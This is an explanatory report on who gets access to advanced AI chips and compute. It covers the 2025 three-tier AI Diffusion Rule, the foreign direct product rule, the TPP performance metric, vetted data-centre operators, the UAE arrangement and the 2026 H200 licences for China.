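# Who counts as a trusted user of advanced AI computing: allied sharing arrangements, chip-export rules and how well they hold

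## What is shared, and what makes someone an insider

Companies train and run advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips installed in data centres. Policy writers call this processing capacity compute. Most countries have little compute and buy or rent what they need from abroad, so their access depends on foreign companies and governments. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022 and later extended some limits to other countries. European states pool supercomputers under a common programme, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia share some military technology among people with security clearances. Each arrangement has insiders, meaning the countries, companies, facilities or people it admits on easier terms than everyone else.

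### Why governments can control compute

A government that wants to limit who can build advanced AI can restrict chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Training a large model takes physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips. Regulators can also measure a chip's operations per second and use that number in a rule.

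The supply chain is also very narrow. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI chip sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains. A rule that binds TSMC and a handful of its customers therefore covers most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

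Buyers of the largest clusters are few and easy to spot. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-chip cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A load that size shows up on electricity meters, and infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared site.

This visibility has limits. Observers cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by power readings alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. They also cannot tell from a heat signature who is using the machines. If the same 100,000 chips were split across a hundred sites, each site would draw under two megawatts, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based controls. Ansari also expects the manufacturing bottleneck to loosen,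 which would leave governments limited time to build better controls on top of it.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The estimates are based on customs records and domestic production data.

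American firms own some of the compute located in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies can also rent chips that they neither own nor host. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of world compute, including foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The gap between a tenth and an eighth doesn't measure how much Chinese companies rent, because the two estimates use different methods and ChinaTalk's also counts smuggled chips. But a rule based on where chips are located will cover different people from a rule based on who uses them.

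The compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, if a country's purchases stay flat, its share of new compute falls by 60% within a year. A supplier can therefore weaken an outsider's position considerably by refusing new sales, even if the outsider keeps all its existing chips.

### Four things to share or withhold

**Chips.** A buyer cannot copy a chip, because only a few plants in the world could make another. Once a chip is delivered, the seller cannot easily get it back. A government that changes its mind can block the next shipment, but delivered chips keep working. Engineers have proposed chips that meter their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment four more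 years.

**Rented time on chips.** The provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer by closing its account, but the customer keeps whatever it has made, such as a trained model that it can download and run elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these export controls, warned cloud companies about this in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It wrote that training a powerful model for a customer from outside a short list of favoured countries created a "substantial risk" of an unlicensed export. The government never enforced the rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, and has since mostly removed it.

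**Access to a running model.** The user sends requests and receives answers, while the supplier keeps both the chips and the model. The supplier can withdraw this access more easily than anything else on this list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. But users keep the answers they have already received, and a developer can train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

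**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single external hard drive. Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing, and once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition but the software spread anyway. The comparison holds for copying but is weaker for use, because people can do little with the weights unless they also have the chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes 35 of them.

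### Exports, licences and chips made abroad

US export law distinguishes between exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS's *Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The term also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer can receive an export while working in California. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a re-export as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a handover within one foreign country. For example, if an American firm sells a server to a company in Malaysia, that is an export. If the company then sells the server to a buyer in Thailand,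 that is a re-export, while passing it to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer.

Any of the three may need a licence, which is permission from BIS for that specific transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying. Renting fits this scheme badly because the owner of the chips ships nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that before June 2026, foreign remote access to US software services had not generally counted as an export. BIS brought some rented chips under its licensing rules on 19 November 2026.

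There is a more basic difficulty. Most AI chips come out of factories in Taiwan, and a server that goes from there to Malaysia never touches American soil. US law applies to it all the same, through the foreign direct product rule. For advanced chips, the November 2024 text of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* works in this order:

1. The item must be on a list of advanced chips, computers and related goods.
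2. It must have a technical link to the United States. Either it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to US export rules, or it comes from a foreign plant that is itself, in whole or in a major part, the direct product of listed US technology or software. A "major component" of a plant means any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included, so one machine can be enough.
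3. The seller must know that the item is going to a country in certain restricted groups, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of those countries.

An item that meets all three conditions is subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for civilian goods with military uses. The seller must still check the item, the destination, the user and the use to determine whether the sale needs a licence, and an exception may apply.

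In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the third condition to every destination. It also put the weights of sufficiently powerful closed models under US jurisdiction if they were trained abroad in facilities that ran on US-controlled chips, much as chips fall under US jurisdiction if they are made in plants with American tools.

### Measuring a chip

Rules of this kind need a way to say which chips count as advanced. The main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

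989 × 16 = 15,824

On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, almost the same as on 16-bit numbers. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot change the score much by quoting speed at a different precision.

Regulators can also use TPP to set quotas. One licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 1.7% of the 100,000-chip cluster described above.

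TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two chips with equal TPP may therefore differ greatly in practical value.

### Five tests of membership

The arrangements differ mostly in what they require of a would-be insider:

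- **Country:** the recipient qualifies by the place where the chips will sit.
- **Operator:** a government vets a particular data-centre operator, which can then receive chips under one general authorisation.
- **Headquarters:** a company counts as belonging to the country where it, or its ultimate parent, has its head office, wherever it operates.
- **Treaty association:** a country outside the European Union signs an agreement that lets it take part in an EU programme on set terms.
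- **Personal clearance:** an individual passes government security vetting, and the partner governments accept the result.

The country and headquarters tests can give opposite results. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary passes a test based on Singapore's standing but fails one based on its parent's address. Such mismatches are common across the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries occupy them. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with its own firms holding one position and production on its territory accounting for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production location alone establishes government control. Both tests use an address as a proxy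 for what officials care about, which is who will end up using the chips and for whom.

Rule-writers often combine tests for this reason. The Diffusion Rule's most generous exception for chips applied only if the recipient was located in a favoured country and both it and its ultimate parent company were headquartered in one.

### Two senses of control

"Control" has two meanings in this debate, and writers often shift between them. One is denying a capability to outsiders. The other is the power a supplier holds over the insiders it has admitted, who come to rely on something it can withdraw. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such a position the chokepoint effect, and Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI.

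An insider cannot easily escape the second kind of control by spending money. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the projects in the index had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still fills it with American chips. American AI companies also depend to some extent on foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. This gives the companies good commercial reasons to keep those customers connected, but the June 2026 order overrode those reasons.

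A policy can succeed at one kind of control while it damages the other. Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest precedent. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, an ally throughout, built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Few companies can make AI chips, so a substitute would be much harder to build and US leverage may last longer. But each use of that leverage against an insider strengthens the case for funding an alternative, which outsiders could then buy too.

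## Sorting by country: the three tiers of 2025 and what followed

The simplest way to decide who may buy chips is by destination. In January 2025 the United States applied this approach worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Earlier chip controls had covered a limited set of destinations, starting with China in October 2022, because BIS believed that military and intelligence services there could benefit from even small numbers of chips. With the new rule, BIS also sought some control over large purchases everywhere else, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of chips working together.

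BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to any buyer in any country, then relaxed the requirement on terms that depended mostly on the buyer's country. A chip counted as advanced at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if its performance per unit of area was high enough. The H100, at about 15,800 TPP, was well above the threshold. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so no buyer had to meet its terms.

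| Tier | Who belonged to it | Terms for a large order |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 favoured destinations | No licence and no ceiling, if the buyer certified how it would use the chips |
| Middle | All countries in neither of the other tiers | Licences up to a national total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
| Outer | Macau and Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, including China | Presumption of denial |

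### The 18 favoured destinations

Twelve of the favoured destinations were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because the destinations had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

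The second reason is vague, and later in the same document BIS describes it differently, in terms of activities with significant economic benefits. BIS also introduces the list without findings on particular countries, so a reader cannot tell which of the two criteria Poland or Israel failed.

The list includes every member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the American chip controls depend on the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are also on the list. BIS does not mention this dependence among its reasons, but it may also help explain the list, since it would have been awkward to ration chips to the countries that make them or supply the machinery.

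A company in the top tier could buy as many chips as it could pay for. To do so without a licence, it had to pass both the country test and the headquarters test, and sign a one-time certificate with three promises:

- It would not rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model to any customer located or headquartered outside the top tier.
- It would not pass the chips to users, or put them to uses, that other US rules prohibit.
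- It would not pass the chips to any company located or headquartered outside the top tier.

BIS could authorise exceptions to all three. The seller also had to report to BIS once a buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

### What a middle-tier country could have

The middle tier had two main allowances, one for each buyer and one for each country. The buyer's allowance, a licence exception for small orders, was up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year. It covered only direct sales from an exporter to the company that would own the chips. Sales through distributors and transfers within a country did not qualify. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

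Anything larger needed a licence, and BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its national allocation. At 15,824 TPP for each H100, that came to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027

That is half of one 100,000-chip cluster for a whole country over three years. Once a country reached the limit, BIS would refuse further licences. The limit applied to the installed base, so a chip that broke or left the country stopped counting. BIS left some doubt about how it would count chips, because it described 790 million TPP as the total for the whole period but also said that officials would add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year".

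The allocation was the same for every country, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Estonia, with about 1.4 million. BIS wanted the limit to let buyers develop any model short of the frontier and to push the more ambitious ones into its vetting programme. It did not try to match the figure to a country's needs. Chips that went to a data-centre operator with validated-end-user status did not count towards the national total.

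A government could also seek a larger allocation for its country by promising the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS could then as much as double the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s. Even with the full increase, the country would still have had a ceiling, unlike Spain or Ireland.

BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for countries in the outer tier. The headquarters test extended that policy to those countries' companies wherever they operated.

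### A buyer in Warsaw

Suppose that a hosting company in Warsaw, with a Polish owner, wanted 6,000 H100s for a new data centre. Under the rule it would have gone through these steps:

1. **Check the chip.** An H100 is far above 4,800 TPP, so the order needs a licence or an exception. It makes no difference that the chips come from Taiwan, because BIS had extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to all destinations.
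2. **Try the top-tier exception.** Poland is not on the list, so the company fails on both location and headquarters.
3. **Try the small-order exception.** The order comes to about 95 million TPP, three and a half times the yearly limit. The company could buy 1,699 chips this year and the same number in each of the next two, and would finish in the fourth year, by which time the H100 would be several generations old.
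4. **Apply for a licence.** The seller files the application with a purchase order or an equally firm contract, and states the total TPP. The order would use 12% of Poland's allocation. If enough is left, BIS presumes approval, and the seller generally has a year to ship.
5. **Look for another way if the allocation has run out.** BIS will refuse the licence. The company can apply to become a validated end user, or the seller can ask BIS to raise Poland's allocation and name Polish officials who could negotiate the assurances. The company can also go on using American models over the internet, which the rule did not restrict.
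6. **Keep track of the chips.** If the company later sells some of them to a firm in Prague, that is a re-export and needs its own authorisation.

The company's own conduct matters at steps 4 and 5, but the outcome at step 4 also depends on how much other Polish buyers have already ordered. BIS planned to publish running totals for each country, so a buyer could have watched the remaining allocation shrink and would have had a reason to order early.

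### A line through the European Union

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list. The other 17 included Austria, Czechia, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, most of them NATO allies of the United States. Outside the EU, the middle tier included Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

For the EU the line caused a legal problem as well as a diplomatic one. The single market rests on the idea that goods, services and companies can cross internal borders freely. A server that goes from Munich to Kraków is not an export under EU customs law, but under US law it is a re-export. The certificate that top-tier buyers had to sign would have affected at least three kinds of ordinary business:

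- **Resale.** A German company could not sell its used servers to a Polish one without permission from Washington.
- **Cloud services.** A German provider could rent a Polish customer enough capacity for everyday work, but not enough to train a frontier model. An identical customer in Belgium could have rented it.
- **Subsidiaries.** A Polish company that built a data centre in Frankfurt could not use the top-tier exception, because its headquarters were in Poland. A German company that built one in Warsaw could not use it either, because the site was in Poland.

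Not all of these cases would have ended in refusal. BIS said it would presume approval for licence applications from buyers "headquartered or located" in favoured destinations, which would have helped the German company in Warsaw. The outcome for the Polish company in Frankfurt was less certain. It was located in a favoured country, but BIS also said buyers headquartered outside the top tier would draw on national allocations.

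The rule would probably have had a bigger effect on where companies chose to build. If an investor were choosing between Portugal and Spain for a 60,000-chip site, the Portuguese site would have exceeded that country's entire allocation unless the operator had passed American vetting. Power prices and land would hardly have mattered. Because the rule was never enforced, there are no data on how much investment it would have moved.

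### The case for a circle of insiders

In September 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, Belfield argued for giving some countries better access to chips than others, because access can reward governments for regulating AI well and the threat of losing it can deter them from stopping. The argument is general and does not defend the rule's list.

Belfield's main proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. A new international agency would set standards for the safe development of frontier AI and check whether states met them. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards again.

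The argument depends on three claims. First, a few suppliers can enforce the agreement. Many steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, based in the United States or one of a handful of allied places, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59. Second, chips are hard to stockpile. They fall behind within a few years of delivery, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. Third, states that regulate their own developers have a reason to join, since they don't want to lose business to a "compute haven" that doesn't regulate.

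Belfield also proposes a tighter group, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together in shared data centres. The proposal follows the example of the F-35 fighter programme, which has three levels of partner country. What partners pay affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how early they get their aircraft. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would bring in companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. In return, the United States would have to share decisions and benefits, and accept more security risks.

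Belfield compares the allied project with one run by private companies and one run by a single government. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. The low ranking for feasibility looks right, since the F-35 programme itself is notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield acknowledges.

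The Diffusion Rule adopted only part of this logic. A company could earn more chips by passing a security review, and a country could earn a doubled allocation, but the preamble describes no standard for earning a place in the top tier. The incentive was therefore fairly weak for most governments. The rule also came from one country's regulator, without a treaty or an agency in which other countries had a voice.

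### Why BIS gave the rule up

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Sellers faced paperwork on large orders almost everywhere and a limit on sales to most countries. BIS could reasonably defend the paperwork, because buyers of fewer than 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence and the allocations gave sellers a three-year forecast to plan around. It was less able to answer concerns about lost sales, because the rule was meant to block some large orders.

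Governments in the middle tier objected to being ranked below others. Belfield had expected large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object to the Secure Chips Agreement on similar grounds, just as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long objected that it unfairly divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. Belfield's reply was that critics must accept political reality, because chip controls already affected the whole world market and had enough support from both American parties to last. Controls on China did last in some form, but the next administration dropped the worldwide system four months after BIS published it, which weakens that reply.

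Sorting by country is also open to objection, because BIS cared about whether chips would reach the wrong hands, and a buyer's country is a crude guide to that. A careful Swiss bank poses less risk than a careless German reseller. BIS admitted that some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country with strong export controls.

BIS's best defence of the rule was that if it restricted only the places where diversion had already happened, buyers could move to the next one, and a worldwide licence requirement would remove that option. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in various uncontrolled countries. Later events partly support this argument. In November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of the rule, it also began requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of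 diversion. But none of the five is an EU country, which suggests that officials now see little need to ration chips to Poland or Portugal to stop smuggling through South-East Asia.

A country with a fixed allocation also has a reason to look for other suppliers. In the short run it would have found little, because Huawei makes so few chips. The risk is more serious over ten years, and a government that had just learned how the United States ranked it would have been more willing to pay for an alternative.

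On balance, the objections are stronger against this particular list than against conditional access in general. The United States could have published the standards behind the list and let any country that met them qualify. This would have answered much of the complaint about ranking countries while still guarding against gaps.

The rule was dropped by announcement, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster writes that during that time companies could not be sure which parts still applied, including parts that restated older guidance.

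### The January 2026 opening to China

The next change came at the other end of the scale. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it meets both of these limits:

- a TPP below 21,000
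- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which is the speed at which the chip can exchange data with its memory

BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it also scores about 15,800 TPP, but it has more and faster memory. The second limit makes up for this, since TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

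Case-by-case review is not a promise of approval. To get even that, the exporter must show that it meets a long list of conditions:

- **American buyers come first.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- **A volume limit.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch.
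- **No military or other prohibited users.** This covers remote access as well as possession. The buyer must describe how it checks its own customers, and the exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Limits on renting.** If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it will not hand over the weights of models trained on them to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
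- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial for exports from there directly to China, so the chips have to enter the United States first. That makes the testing possible. It also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on the chips when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

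BIS also left the headquarters test in place for Chinese companies abroad. The odd result is that if ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, applies for H200s, BIS will consider the application on its merits if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai but presume denial if they are for one in Malaysia.

### What China received

Washington approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips shipped at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee on 14 July 2026 that "very few" H200s had shipped under the licences, a quantity he called "trivial".

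In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow.

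Many of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong has its own customs system, so the chips have arrived in China under US rules but not under Beijing's.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

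The two figures are hard to reconcile. If all 600,000 chips came from those sales, Nvidia charged about $4,000 for each. But the prices Reuters reports for eight-chip servers in mainland China imply closer to $40,000 a chip in late 2025, before a shortage tripled server prices. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 120,000 chips. The stockpile may include chips from other sales or other routes, or the sources may have overestimated it. Kress's figure comes from company accounts, so it is the safer guide to licensed sales.

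### An outer tier without a fixed edge

The 2025 Diffusion Rule treated even a few advanced chips as too many for China. A year later the United States was willing to sell China a chip at least as capable as the H100, in quantities that depended on American sales. Under the rule, all the buyers in Poland, a middle-tier country, could together have licensed about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027 without special assurances or vetted operators. In 2026 the United States cleared ByteDance alone for up to 100,000 H200s.

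Chinese companies still cannot buy Blackwell chips, and a licence for the H200 comes with conditions that no buyer in Germany or Japan has to meet. But access now depends on the generation of chip as well as the buyer's country, and the US government can change the rules whenever it chooses. The decision to allow H200 sales followed trade talks and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and the next government or the next summit could reverse it. A company planning a data centre over five years cannot assume that the rules it faces today will last.

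Beijing's response also complicates the theory that access rewards good conduct. Belfield assumes that states want the chips badly enough to accept conditions, but China's government was offered access and restricted imports anyway, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

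## Sorting by operator: vetted data centres and bilateral deals

Judging chip buyers only by country excludes careful companies in restricted countries. The United States has given some of these companies access through a published programme, open to any data-centre operator willing to be vetted, and through deals with individual governments, mostly in the Persian Gulf. In both cases, American officials decide whether to approve a specific company.

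### What an operator had to show

Since 2007 BIS has let some companies in China and India receive controlled goods under a general authorisation. In October 2024 it extended this authorisation to data centres, on terms published in the Federal Register (2024). An approved operator, called a validated end user, could receive chips and other controlled equipment without a new licence for each shipment. Operators could apply from any country where the chips needed a licence, except countries in Country Group D:5. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, a law firm's client note, lists Egypt, Pakistan, Vietnam, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the eligible countries. BIS expected only about ten applications.

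The application was closer to a security audit than to an ordinary licence form. The operator had to describe:

- its current and likely customers, and any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists
- the physical security of each site, and its rules on which employees could reach the machines
- a cybersecurity plan that followed US government standards, with logging, staff vetting and incident reports
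- how much computing each intended use required, and how it controlled its cloud customers' access
- how it would keep prohibited suppliers' equipment out of the building

A company's approval still depended partly on its country. The country's government had to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe use of the technology, and reviewers also looked at the country's own export controls. A well-run operator in a country with an indifferent government would probably have failed.

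Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed each application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If they approved it, BIS sent a letter that listed what the operator could receive and on what conditions. The operator might have to bar people working for countries of concern, limit the computing power it rented to those countries' companies, and admit American inspectors.

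Every January and July after approval, the operator had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, with the dates they arrived and who received them, and a list of its customers and what each was doing. It could move chips between its own approved sites within a country, but it needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else or send them abroad.

BIS doesn't get this information from most buyers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS can usually add up what a buyer has received, but it can't tell from that total what the buyer still has.

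BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an operator's status, in whole or in part, under a clause that lists no grounds and sets no notice period. It also treated everything in an application as a continuing promise, so an operator that took on a new owner or a new kind of customer had to report the change promptly. A refused applicant could still apply for ordinary licences. BIS has removed companies under the older programme. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* of December 2024 did so in the same rule that added others to the agency's main trade blacklist.

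### Universal and national operators

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre programme into two versions. Universal status was for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations. One approval covered sites almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, though the operator had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre. In exchange, BIS limited where the operator could place its computing power.

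Suppose that an American company with universal status owned 100,000 identical chips. It had to keep:

- at least 50,000 in the United States, because no more than 50% could go abroad
- at least 75,000 in the United States and the favoured destinations combined, because no more than 25% could go anywhere else
- no more than 7,000 in any single country outside that group, because of a 7% limit

The company would have needed at least four countries to place the full 25,000 outside the group, since three would hold only 21,000. It could have put the remaining 25,000 in places such as Britain and Japan. The 50% limit applied only to American operators, so a Japanese one could have kept its whole fleet in Spain.

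The percentages favoured large companies. An operator that wanted a 20,000-chip site in Portugal would have needed about 286,000 chips in total. An operator with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Portugal, more than the country's entire allocation for ordinary licences. Portugal's access to large-scale computing would therefore have depended partly on how fast American cloud companies built data centres in the United States.

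National status was open to companies from middle-tier countries. BIS capped the computing power that each operator could have in each country, and raised the cap over time:

| Period | Cap for one operator in one country (TPP) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 H100s |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 H100s |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 H100s |
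| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 H100s |

These caps apply to the total number of installed chips, not yearly purchases. BIS set them to stay about 12 months behind the size of the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced model. Several operators could work in the same country, each with its own cap.

By 2027 a single vetted company could have held more than six times as many chips as all the unvetted buyers in its country combined, which gave large buyers a strong reason to accept inspection. When one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed vetting.

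### Why the Gulf states needed deals

When BIS dropped the tiers in May 2025, it went back to requiring chip licences for a narrower set of destinations, including those in Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. A buyer in Warsaw could now order any number of H100s without a licence, while a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh still needed one. The Gulf states also had the money and energy for very large data centres, which gave them and the United States a reason to negotiate.

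The United States and the UAE reached a technology cooperation deal that month. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

The Gulf companies' own licences came more slowly and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell chip has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so each licence exceeded the three-year allocation that the Diffusion Rule would have given the company's whole country.

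### The UAE's list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS turned the UAE arrangement into a regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It took the country out of group D:4 and put it into A:5, a group of favoured countries that get easier terms for many controlled goods. That would normally have ended the chip licence requirement for every buyer there. BIS kept the requirement and exempted only approved recipients, an arrangement that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes as an entity-specific approval framework. The initial recipients were:

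- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise

Every end user of the chips must be an approved recipient, so G42 cannot buy them for an unlisted local company. Other American restrictions on users and uses still apply. Since November 2026 these have included a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to Chinese companies.

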